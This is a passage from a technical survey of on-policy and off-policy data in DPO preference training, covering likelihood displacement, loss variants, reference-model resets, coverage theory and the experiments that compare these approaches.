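The ratio grows without limit as the rejected response becomes less likely. An on-policy rejected response starts with a higher probability, so the ratio takes longer to become large.

The algebra is right, but it exaggerates the imbalance because training adjusts parameters, not probabilities. In the toy example, the derivative of $\pi^-$ with respect to its own logit is $\pi^-(1-\pi^-)$, which cancels the $\pi^-$ in the denominator, so the push on the logit stays bounded and fades as the margin grows. The parameter update always gives equal weight to the log-probability gradients of the two responses. The exploding derivative is therefore not enough by itself to show that the downward push dominates.

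Yan and colleagues first trained a small network to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. They gave responses an initial probability of 0.12 to imitate on-policy data and 0.02 to imitate off-policy data. When both chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12, the correct response reached a probability of about 0.6 and little probability moved to responses outside the pairs. Over a longer run, however, the probability of the chosen responses rose and then fell even in this setup. The network saw the same few pairs hundreds of times, whereas DPO on a language model typically lasts one epoch.

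They then trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics. For on-policy pairs, each model wrote eight answers per problem, and GPT-4, given the standard solution, picked the best and worst. For off-policy pairs, the chosen answer was the dataset's solution and the rejected one came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table gives the share of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

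| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

For the smaller model, the source of the rejected answer mattered most. Both versions with rejected answers from outside the model finished below the starting point, as the squeezing account predicts. The probability of the rejected answers fell most slowly when the model wrote both answers.

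The larger model does not show this pattern. Training it only on outside pairs improved its score by about two points, leaving it less than a point below the score from training on its own pairs. Mixed pairs gave almost no change. The share of answers with at least four marks out of five was nearly the same for own pairs (54.8%) and outside pairs (54.6%). Yan and colleagues' conclusion that off-policy data degrades performance is too broad for these results. GPT-4 also selected the on-policy pairs and graded the trained models. In the mixed pairs, a model could learn to recognise the author instead of the better answer.

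Yan and colleagues trained a 33-billion-parameter reward model and a DPO policy on the same fixed pairs and tracked how often each ranked held-out pairs correctly. The reward model improved steadily, while the DPO policy fluctuated in accuracy and showed more signs of overfitting. Since both used the same data, off-policy data alone does not explain the difference.

### Similar responses and likelihood displacement

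The squeezing calculation leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. Suppose that in the toy example B is chosen and D is rejected. B's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the others don't change because the effects of the two pushes on them cancel exactly. The probabilities become 0.40, 0.54, 0.07 and 0.0002, so the chosen response gains a lot of probability at the expense of the favourite.

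In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO can never lower the probability of the chosen response in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, with single-token responses and fixed inputs to the last layer. Squeezing therefore cannot fully explain likelihood displacement, the fall in chosen probabilities while the preference loss improves. Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel when the two tokens follow the same text, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the preceding texts are dissimilar. In real pairs this happens after the first token that differs, because the rejected answer's later tokens then follow text that never appears in the chosen answer.

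Razin and colleagues showed that displacement also occurs without any such difference. They gave models a statement and asked them to agree or disagree in one token. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
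|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |

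Some of these falls are harmless. Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved probability to versions of "Yes" with different capitalization or a space in front. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" was catastrophic because it made "Yes" more likely.

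The explanation is in the part of the network that the simple classifier holds fixed. A language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector called a hidden embedding. Every token also has a vector, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points in that direction.

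An example with made-up numbers shows how this can go wrong. The first coordinate of each word's vector measures agreement and the second measures how plain the word is, with "No" at $(-2, 1)$, "Never" at $(-3, 0)$ and "Yes" at $(2, 1)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(1, 1)$. Adding this vector to the hidden embedding lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, but raises that of "Yes" by 3. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 2, as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes the negative meaning that training should have kept.

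For longer answers, the hidden embeddings of the two responses also matter. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The first term measures the similarity between the two responses, and the second subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the dataset before training.

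To test the prediction, the researchers ranked the pairs in two public datasets by CHES and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of displacement perfectly. Chosen responses lost the most probability in high-scoring pairs and gained probability in low-scoring ones. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, so the researchers used a length-normalised version of CHES when filtering data.

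### A failure with the model's own answers

The most serious case involved safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. Each model generated two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers had the same label, a reward model determined which was preferred.

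Training meant only to increase refusals lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

This failure occurred with data that was on-policy in the usual sense, since the model being trained wrote both answers in every pair. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO then trained the model to make one refusal more likely and the other less likely, and probability shifted to answers that complied with the request. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices did not cause the failure.

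The researchers also trained the models on SORRY-Bench's own answers, which various other models had written and people had labelled. With these off-policy pairs, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall. In this experiment, training was more stable with the off-policy pairs, which is the reverse of the central claim about on-policy data.

Using the model's own answers probably did not cause the fall in the refusal rate, however. The refusal rate rose when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of the model's own pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and keeping up to 15% also worked. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen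 answers prevented the fall but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

Ren and Sutherland warn about rejected responses that are too improbable, and Razin and colleagues warn about pairs that are too similar. On-policy sampling makes improbable rejected responses less of a risk but can produce more pairs that are too similar, especially when a model already behaves well and gives much the same answer every time. Pairing the best response with the worst and requiring a minimum score gap would remove many of these similar pairs if the score measured refusal. A general quality score might not help, because two refusals could still receive clearly different scores.

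The pairs in this experiment were on-policy only at the start, because each model sampled its answers once. If the models had sampled again during training, the new compliant answers would have begun to appear in the data, and the judge would have labelled them as rejected. That might have stopped the decline, but Razin and colleagues did not test it. They point out that repeated preference training often starts from a model that is already fairly well aligned, as in their experiment.

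### Reweighting pairs or changing the loss

A developer with off-policy pairs can give more weight to those that the model might have written. *WPO* (2024), short for weighted preference optimization, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a weight for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

Each pair's weight reflects the probabilities of its two responses under the current policy, so a pair counts heavily only if both responses are likely. The weights are derived by supposing that we sample two responses from the policy and look up their label in the existing dataset. Pairs the policy is unlikely to produce would rarely come up.

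Raw probabilities would be unusable as weights for long answers. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 is about 130,000 times as likely as one whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8. A practical version therefore has to adjust for length.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO does not correctly convert off-policy data into on-policy data. The standard correction, importance weighting, divides a response's probability under the policy by its probability under the source that wrote it. WPO leaves out this division, so responses that were common in the source still count too much. In the same paper's experiments, WPO still consistently improved on DPO. That fits the squeezing account, since the weights weaken the update against improbable rejected responses even if the correction is inexact.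 The weights would do little about pairs of similar responses, and they can't supply good answers that the dataset lacks.

Other remedies change the training step instead of the data. Yan and colleagues use separate values of $\beta$ for the chosen and rejected responses, and set the rejected response's lower so that its probability falls more slowly. When they fixed the chosen response's $\beta$ at 0.1, lowering the rejected response's $\beta$ below about 0.08 did not further improve a poem-writing model. They suggest that DPO behaves like SFT when it pushes down the rejected response too weakly.

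Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, adapt sharpness-aware minimization from supervised learning. The technique first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, then applies the gradient computed there to the original parameters. This discourages steps whose effects would change rapidly if the parameters were slightly different, but it nearly doubles the computation needed for training. Luo and colleagues perturb only the output layer, which adds almost no computation.

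In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of chosen responses, slowed the fall in probability of rejected ones, and stopped the probability of the most confident responses from growing. Its theory uses the same fixed-input classifier as Ren and Sutherland and treats the upward and downward pushes separately. It therefore omits the changes in hidden embeddings that Razin and colleagues say cause displacement, so the measurements are better evidence for the method than the derivation.

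In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) observe that the DPO loss follows equally well from an objective whose KL penalty covers drift from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. Each of these responses contributes a penalty proportional to $\rho \log \rho$, where $\rho$ is its probability divided by the reference model's. This penalty is smallest when $\rho = 1/e$, or about 37%. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the dataset, the best policy under this objective lowers both the chosen and the rejected response to about 37% of their probability under the reference model or less, whoever wrote the pair.

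Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty of $\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$, which is smallest when the probability has not changed. The implicit reward becomes $\beta \log\rho / \rho$ instead of $\beta\log\rho$. If the chosen response falls to a tenth of its original probability, its implicit reward is ten times as negative as under DPO, so the loss strongly penalizes the fall. SquaredPO also requires smaller changes in probability. A 73% prediction at $\beta = 0.1$ requires the 22,000-fold shift in the odds under DPO, but under SquaredPO the rejected response only has to fall to about 17% of its original probability if the chosen one does not change. However, there is no benefit in raising the chosen response beyond $e$ times its original probability, because its implicit reward declines after that point.

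Pipano and colleagues used SquaredPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on a public dataset of Reddit summaries. They report less displacement than with DPO, more resistance to over-optimisation and competitive results on standard benchmarks. The summaries came from outside the model, so the experiment shows that a different loss function can make off-policy training steadier, but not whether SquaredPO would have prevented the loss of refusals seen when training on the model's own pairs.

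## Repeated rounds of sampling and training

Working in rounds keeps the data close to the policy as it changes. After each round of sampling, scoring, pairing and training, the newly trained model generates the next round's responses. Developers have to decide whether to update the reference model as well, and how long to train before sampling again.

### Keeping or resetting the reference model

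If the reference model stays the same, every round of DPO aims for the same ideal policy. If the developer replaces it with the latest checkpoint each time, every round applies the reward again. After $K$ rounds, each trained to its exact solution, the policy is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the same as a single round with $\beta$ divided by $K$. In the earlier example of a dull and a good response, with $\beta = 1$, the good one's probability rises from 10% to 23% after one round, 69% after three and 94% after five. With the original reference model it would stay at 23%.

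Kim and colleagues therefore advise against resetting the reference in on-policy DPO, because the policy ends up giving only the highest-reward response. They tested this prediction on REBEL, a method that fits differences in implicit reward to differences in a reward model's scores and resets the reference every round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. A corrected version, which subtracts some of the implicit reward gained in earlier rounds, improved every round and reached 44.1%. The results fit the theory, but a decline of less than one percentage point is weak evidence.

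Other experiments favour resetting the reference model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with online DPO. When they left the reference model unchanged, answer length collapsed and the reward on validation problems was lower.

Frequent resets of the reference model may even make fresh samples unnecessary. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a fixed dataset of other models' responses. They reset the reference model every step and limited how much any one token's probability ratio could affect the loss. The result matched online training, and most of the improvement came from the resets. This worked only with suitable data. Training on the quarter of the responses that were least likely under the starting model gave significantly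 worse results. They also found that in mathematics training with GRPO, resetting every step made the reward collapse, while resetting every 12 to 24 steps kept training stable.

These findings are compatible with the formula, which is a reason for concern about many long rounds. The formula assumes that each round reaches its exact solution, but a few training steps between resets move the policy much less than that. A small number of resets also just relaxes the KL penalty, which may help if the original $\beta$ was too strict.

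### Large batches or fresh pairs at every step

Lanchantin and colleagues also varied how often they updated the model that generated the responses. At one extreme, the starting model generated all of them, and at the other, the current policy generated new ones for every training step. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after separate training on user requests.

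| Training steps between updates | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never updated | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | – |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 5 | – | 78.7% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Updating the sampling model helped a great deal, but updating it at every step was little or no better than updating it every ten steps. Less frequent updates are also more efficient, because the developer can generate and score many responses in parallel. The longest workable interval depends on the task. An interval of 100 steps worked for mathematics but was too unstable for user requests, where 32 steps already covered all 1,000 training prompts.

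Even the never-updated version used the model's own responses, so the gap isn't due to another author's style. However, the researchers updated the reference model along with the sampling model in some runs, so fresher responses may not explain the whole gain. They also report that DPO training often diverged suddenly, and that raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that damps updates when gradients are tiny, made this less common.

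### Coverage

The usual theoretical explanation for the benefit of fresh samples is coverage, meaning how well the data represents the responses of the ideal policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure how well a data source $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ by the largest ratio of their probabilities:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

A lower $C$ means better coverage. If the ideal policy gives some response 50% of the time and the data source gives it 1% of the time, $C$ is at least 50.

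A fixed dataset becomes less informative as the policy improves. If 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are good, only about 2% of random pairs contain one good and one bad answer. Once training has raised the share of good answers to 20%, 32% of newly sampled pairs contain both kinds, compared with about 2% of the original pairs. The original dataset also contains almost no comparisons between two good answers, which the policy now needs to improve further. Newly sampled pairs eventually lose their advantage for separating good answers from bad ones, because only about 2% of them contain both kinds when 99% of answers are good.

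Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO is guaranteed to find the ideal policy only if the dataset covers every policy the model could become. For reinforcement learning, covering the policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model is enough, because the method measures that divergence on samples from the current policy. Moving probability to unfamiliar responses therefore raises the penalty. Offline DPO takes no such samples, and its policy can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

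The weaker condition can still be hard to meet. A policy within 0.1 nats of the reference could make one response 22,000 times as likely if it raised that response's probability to only 1%.

Song and colleagues combined the two approaches by applying the DPO loss to offline pairs and adding a KL penalty measured on unlabelled samples from the current policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, this hybrid beat DPO on win rate and stayed closer to the reference model. On-policy samples can therefore limit drift even when they aren't used as preference pairs. The theorem doesn't cover repeated rounds of DPO, because it applies to reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on a fixed dataset.

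### The coverage improvement principle

Kim and colleagues analyse repeated DPO with the original reference model in every round. Their coverage improvement principle is that training on a large enough batch moves the policy into a region around the ideal policy where coverage is better, which makes the next batch more informative. The same happens in later rounds.

Let $r_k$ be a bound on the distance between the policy's parameters and the ideal ones after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$. Coverage here compares how much the features of the responses vary under the ideal policy and under the sampling policy. In simplified form, the result for one round is

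$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx a\,C(r_k)$$

where $a$ is inversely proportional to the batch size, ignoring logarithms. For illustration, take the paper's crude upper bound $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 3 and $a = 1/400$. The distance falls to 1.0 after one round, then to 0.14, 0.057 and 0.053. If the starting model had written all four batches, $C$ would have stayed at 403 and the final distance would be about 0.50.

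The example also shows why there is a minimum batch size. With batches a tenth as large, the bound after one round is 3.2, so there is no guarantee of any progress. Once the policy is close to the ideal one, coverage can hardly improve, and only a larger batch reduces the remaining error, which comes from random variation in the labels. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more samples at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

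To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the ideal parameters, any learner restricted to samples from the starting model needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case, where $C$ is the starting model's coverage. For on-policy DPO, the part of the number of samples that depends on coverage grows only as $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factors multiplying $C$ are 10,000 and about 4.6, respectively.

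That comparison overstates the saving, because on-policy DPO also needs on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $R$ bounds the initial distance. Suppose $R = 10$ and $C = e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning from the starting model's samples takes 220 million comparisons and on-policy DPO takes 1 million. The saving is still large, but about 220-fold rather than 2,000-fold.

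The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and each label is a random draw from the true preference probabilities. If a biased judge supplies the labels, the policy converges to the judge's preferences.
- The policy is a linear softmax model, in which a response's log-probability changes by a weighted sum of fixed features. A real language model also changes its features during training.
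- This class of policies contains the ideal policy, and each round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss.

The lower bound for offline learning is also specific to data from the starting model. If another model wrote the dataset, that model's coverage replaces the starting model's in the formula. Offline learning could therefore need far fewer samples from an outside dataset that already resembles the ideal policy's responses. The theory supports using data with good coverage, and repeated on-policy sampling is one way to get it.

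Kim and colleagues propose another method that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half comes from a fixed distribution calculated before training. This distribution is a G-optimal design, a tool from experimental statistics that spreads the data to minimise the largest prediction error for any response. The designed half gives the first round's policy good coverage, and the on-policy half of the next batch then makes the estimate precise. The number of samples needed no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. However, each prompt needs its own design, and the main experiments don't include this sampler. The method also deliberately adds off-policy data, for theoretical reasons.

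### Whether the gains continue

Kim and colleagues tested repeated sampling directly by training a Pythia model with about a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In each of five rounds, the current policy generated two summaries per post and a larger reward model labelled them. The control model trained for five epochs on the summaries from round one, so both versions used the model's own text. Averaged over five runs, the repeated version had a much higher final reward and win rate, as judged by a separate language model. The control stopped improving early and got worse after the first epoch.

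When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on general chat, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three epochs of off-policy DPO. On-policy training was therefore slightly worse than the full off-policy run after one round, but better after two. The gains shrank from about 8 points in the first round to 3 in the second and 2 in the third. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the win rate would level off or eventually fall.

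### When repeated rounds fail to settle

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, drop the assumption of Bradley–Terry preferences and reach less favourable conclusions. They mainly analyse identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that rewards a response for its chance of being preferred to another sampled response. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, one round changes the policy to

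$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,\exp(b\,P\mu_t), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_0$$

The matrix $P$ contains the probability that each response beats each of the others, so $P\mu_t$ gives each response's chance of beating a sample from the data source $\mu_t$. A share $\lambda$ of that data is on-policy, and the rest comes from a fixed source $\mu_0$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ keeps the original reference, while $\alpha = 1$ replaces it completely with the latest policy. The update strength $b$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the KL-regularised objective.

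The rounds are certain to converge to a single policy if

$$\alpha + \frac{b\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac12 \big\rVert_2 < 1$$

where the norm measures how far the preferences are from coin flips. A developer can therefore make convergence more likely by keeping more of the original reference, weakening the updates or mixing in outside data.

Without such precautions, cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. If $\mu_0$ and the original reference are uniform, an even split between the three is unstable when

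$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 b^2 \lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

When $a = 0.3$, each winner is preferred 80% of the time. With the original reference and entirely on-policy data, oscillation then begins once $b$ exceeds 5.8. If half the data comes from the fixed source, the threshold rises to 11.5. At $b = 10$, which corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.1, the on-policy version would oscillate, while the mixed version would return to an even split after a small disturbance. If the latest policy always replaces the reference, any amount of on-policy data makes the even split unstable.

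Consistent preferences can cause a different failure. When the responses have a clear ranking and the reference fully resets each round, the policy converges to giving only the top response, which agrees with the formula for repeated resets. If the policy keeps some of the original reference, it doesn't collapse completely, but Chen and colleagues prove that it can come arbitrarily close as $b\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows. They conclude that more on-policy data increases the concentration, but their bound supports this only partly because it also contains a factor of $1-\lambda$ and becomes uninformative when nearly all the data is on-policy.

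These results are consistent with those of Kim and colleagues, whose assumptions rule out cycles and whose algorithm never resets the reference. Reward models that give each response a single score also rule out cycles, so the risk comes from pairwise judges and from groups of people with different priorities.

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues built preference matrices from human ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset and simulated 3,000 rounds on each. Both oscillation and concentration increased with $\alpha$ and with $b\lambda$. The simulations don't show how common cycles are in practice. Only 118 matrices were cyclic, while 4,924 had a consistent ranking. The researchers had also compared different pairs on different qualities, which makes cycles more likely. They did not train any language models, and they simulated many more rounds than the few that developers usually run.

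### How the sampler affects speed

A process that converges may still converge slowly. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how many training steps DPO needs to converge when every gradient is exact and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They measure error as the difference between the true reward gap and the implicit one. If pairs are sampled uniformly from all responses, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. If the sampler mixes uniform pairs with pairs guided by the policy's own implicit rewards, the bound is $0.611^{\,2^T-1}$. After five steps, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002.

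The gain comes from the shape of the sigmoid in the DPO loss. The curve is flat where the reward gap is large, so an error in such a gap changes the predicted preference only slightly and produces a weak gradient. Sampling pairs with large gaps more often compensates for the weak gradient, so the errors in all pairs shrink at nearly the same rate.

Shi and colleagues group plain on-policy DPO with the uniform sampler, which is slower. Pairing the best of several samples with the worst approximates part of a faster sampler, which is another reason to use rejection sampling. Their practical version draws some pairs from the current policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a distribution that exaggerates how the policy has changed from the reference model, and the other comes from a blend of the policy and the reference model.

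The differences were much smaller in real training than in theory. After three rounds on a safety dataset, the new sampler won 80.7% of comparisons with the reference model, compared with 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 73.3% for ordinary DPO. On a set of general prompts, the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and picked the winners, so these gains may not reflect better answers. When gradients are noisy, the theory guarantees only that the error falls steadily to a level set by the noise.

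### Reducing the cost of each round

Repeated sampling is expensive, and a developer can save compute by using fewer prompts. DOTA, a method described by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, selects prompts before the model has answered most of them. It groups similar prompts, generates pairs for a few prompts from a group, and gives each pair the score

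$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The score is high when the model finds the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. A bandit algorithm then decides where to sample next, balancing high-scoring groups against rarely sampled ones. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after three rounds.

| Prompts used per round | Compute | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
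|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 42.43 | 52.90 | 45.79 |
| 30%, selected by DOTA | about 30% | 42.79 | 52.60 | 45.57 |
| 30%, random | about 30% | 39.25 | 49.44 | 42.89 |

DOTA matched the full prompt set's performance using about a third of the compute. Random selection saved just as much compute but lost roughly three points of performance, so DOTA's benefit is avoiding that loss. The theoretical case for the score is weaker than these results. Zhang and colleagues want to find pairs with large gradients, but their approximation gives every pair nearly the same weight. The gradient's size then depends on how quickly the log-probabilities change with the parameters, which the score doesn't measure.

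*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested a different selection method, which generated responses for every prompt in the candidate pool, chose the prompts with the most uncertain answers, and then kept the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, this method did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the current policy's responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random choice to work well.

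Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained for harmlessness with a safety-specific judge, random selection lowered its average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the DOTA experiments, SeRA, an earlier method that also selects generated pairs by their implicit reward gap, beat random selection by only 0.3 points on Llama-3-8B. Pairs with large gaps are often ones the policy already ranks confidently, whereas DOTA looks for pairs where the policy favours the wrong response. DOTA also avoids generating answers to the prompts it skips, which methods that select pairs after generation cannot do.

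## Experiments comparing on-policy and off-policy pairs

A fair test of on-policy data would change only which model generates the responses. This is hard because switching models usually also changes the quality of the responses, how much the two responses in each pair differ, and how likely the text is under the policy. The main comparisons control for only some of these factors, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

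### Fresh and stale samples from the same model

Tajwar and colleagues ran the most systematic of the early comparisons, separating two factors that often occur together. The first is on-policy sampling, where the policy generates new responses as it changes. The second is a negative gradient, where the loss actively lowers the probability of some responses. DPO on a fixed dataset uses only a negative gradient, repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own best samples uses only on-policy sampling, and PPO uses both.

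One experiment on sampling fixed the number of responses per update, used each response once, and varied how many responses the policy generated in each batch. When the batch is large, later updates train on responses from an older version of the policy. The experiment therefore compares fresher and staler samples from one model and doesn't test responses from other sources.

The first experiment used a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses an action and immediately receives a reward. The prompt was one token, the response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward was the average of the response tokens' known scores. In one version the best tokens were rare under the starting policy, and in the other they were common. Samples from a more recent policy gave better results in both versions, but older samples hurt results much less when the best tokens were common.

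The next tasks used language models and rewards based on length, so the true reward was known even though the policy trained against a learned reward model. PPO did better with fresher samples when the gowas the shortest possible answer, and also in a harder version where the researchers had cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to short random lengths. Freshness made almost no difference when the goal was an answer of average length, which the starting model already tended to give.

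Finally, they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary user instructions, and scored it with a separate reward model that stood in for human preferences. Fresher samples again gave higher scores with two methods other than DPO: REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and a method that imitates the model's own samples in proportion to their reward.

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling helps most when the reference model rarely gives the best answers. But their tasks make rare answers unusually easy to reach, because the policy can improve in small steps. Each better token raises the bandit reward a little, and each cut brings an answer closer to the shortest one. A model that almost never solves a problem and gets no credit for partial progress cannot improve this way.

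PPO worked about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, which the researchers attribute to its correction for samples that the policy has moved away from. Fine-tuning on the best of N samples, which has no such correction, improved with a second update per sample but got worse with many.

### The negative gradient and its combination with fresh samples

Tajwar and colleagues fixed the dataset and varied the loss to isolate the effect of the negative gradient. In the bandit problem, fine-tuning on the best responses performed much worse than IPO, which also lowers the probability of bad responses. Adding a term with that effect to the fine-tuning loss closed the gap. With language models, DPO beat fine-tuning on the chosen responses in both shortest-answer tasks, on AlpacaFarm, and on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B. The two methods performed about equally well when the target was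 an answer of average length.

On-policy data looks less favourable when judged by the probabilities of the responses. For AlpacaFarm, Tajwar and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the 1.4-billion-parameter starting model, and DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. On UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, DPO on Mistral-7B raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. Tajwar and colleagues think the UltraFeedback pairs avoided likelihood displacement because their two responses were more distinct and the model had more capacity. Razin and colleagues also found that similar responses cause displacement, but the models in the two experiments differed in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

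The researchers also combined the two factors by running DPO and IPO on pairs from on-policy rejection sampling. In the bandit problem, this beat both offline IPO and on-policy imitation without a negative gradient. In the shortest-answer tasks, on-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO and PPO and reached better results. All the methods did about equally well on average-length answers. The gains are good reason to expect the two factors to help each other, but they come from experiments with toy rewards.

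### Mode-seeking

Tajwar and colleagues explain both benefits through the direction of the KL divergence. Let $p$ be the current policy and $q$ the ideal one. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples minimises a form of the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, which averages over what the policy writes. Imitating selected responses from a fixed dataset minimises a forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, which averages over what the target would write. If each response has its own logit, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logits by

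$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big[q(y) - p(y)\big], \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p(y)\Big[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, A and B, and a mediocre one, C. The model already gives A fairly often and B rarely. The table shows the probabilities after one step with $\eta = 1$.

| Response | Before | Target | After a forward step | After a reverse step |
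|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| B (good) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| C (mediocre) | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

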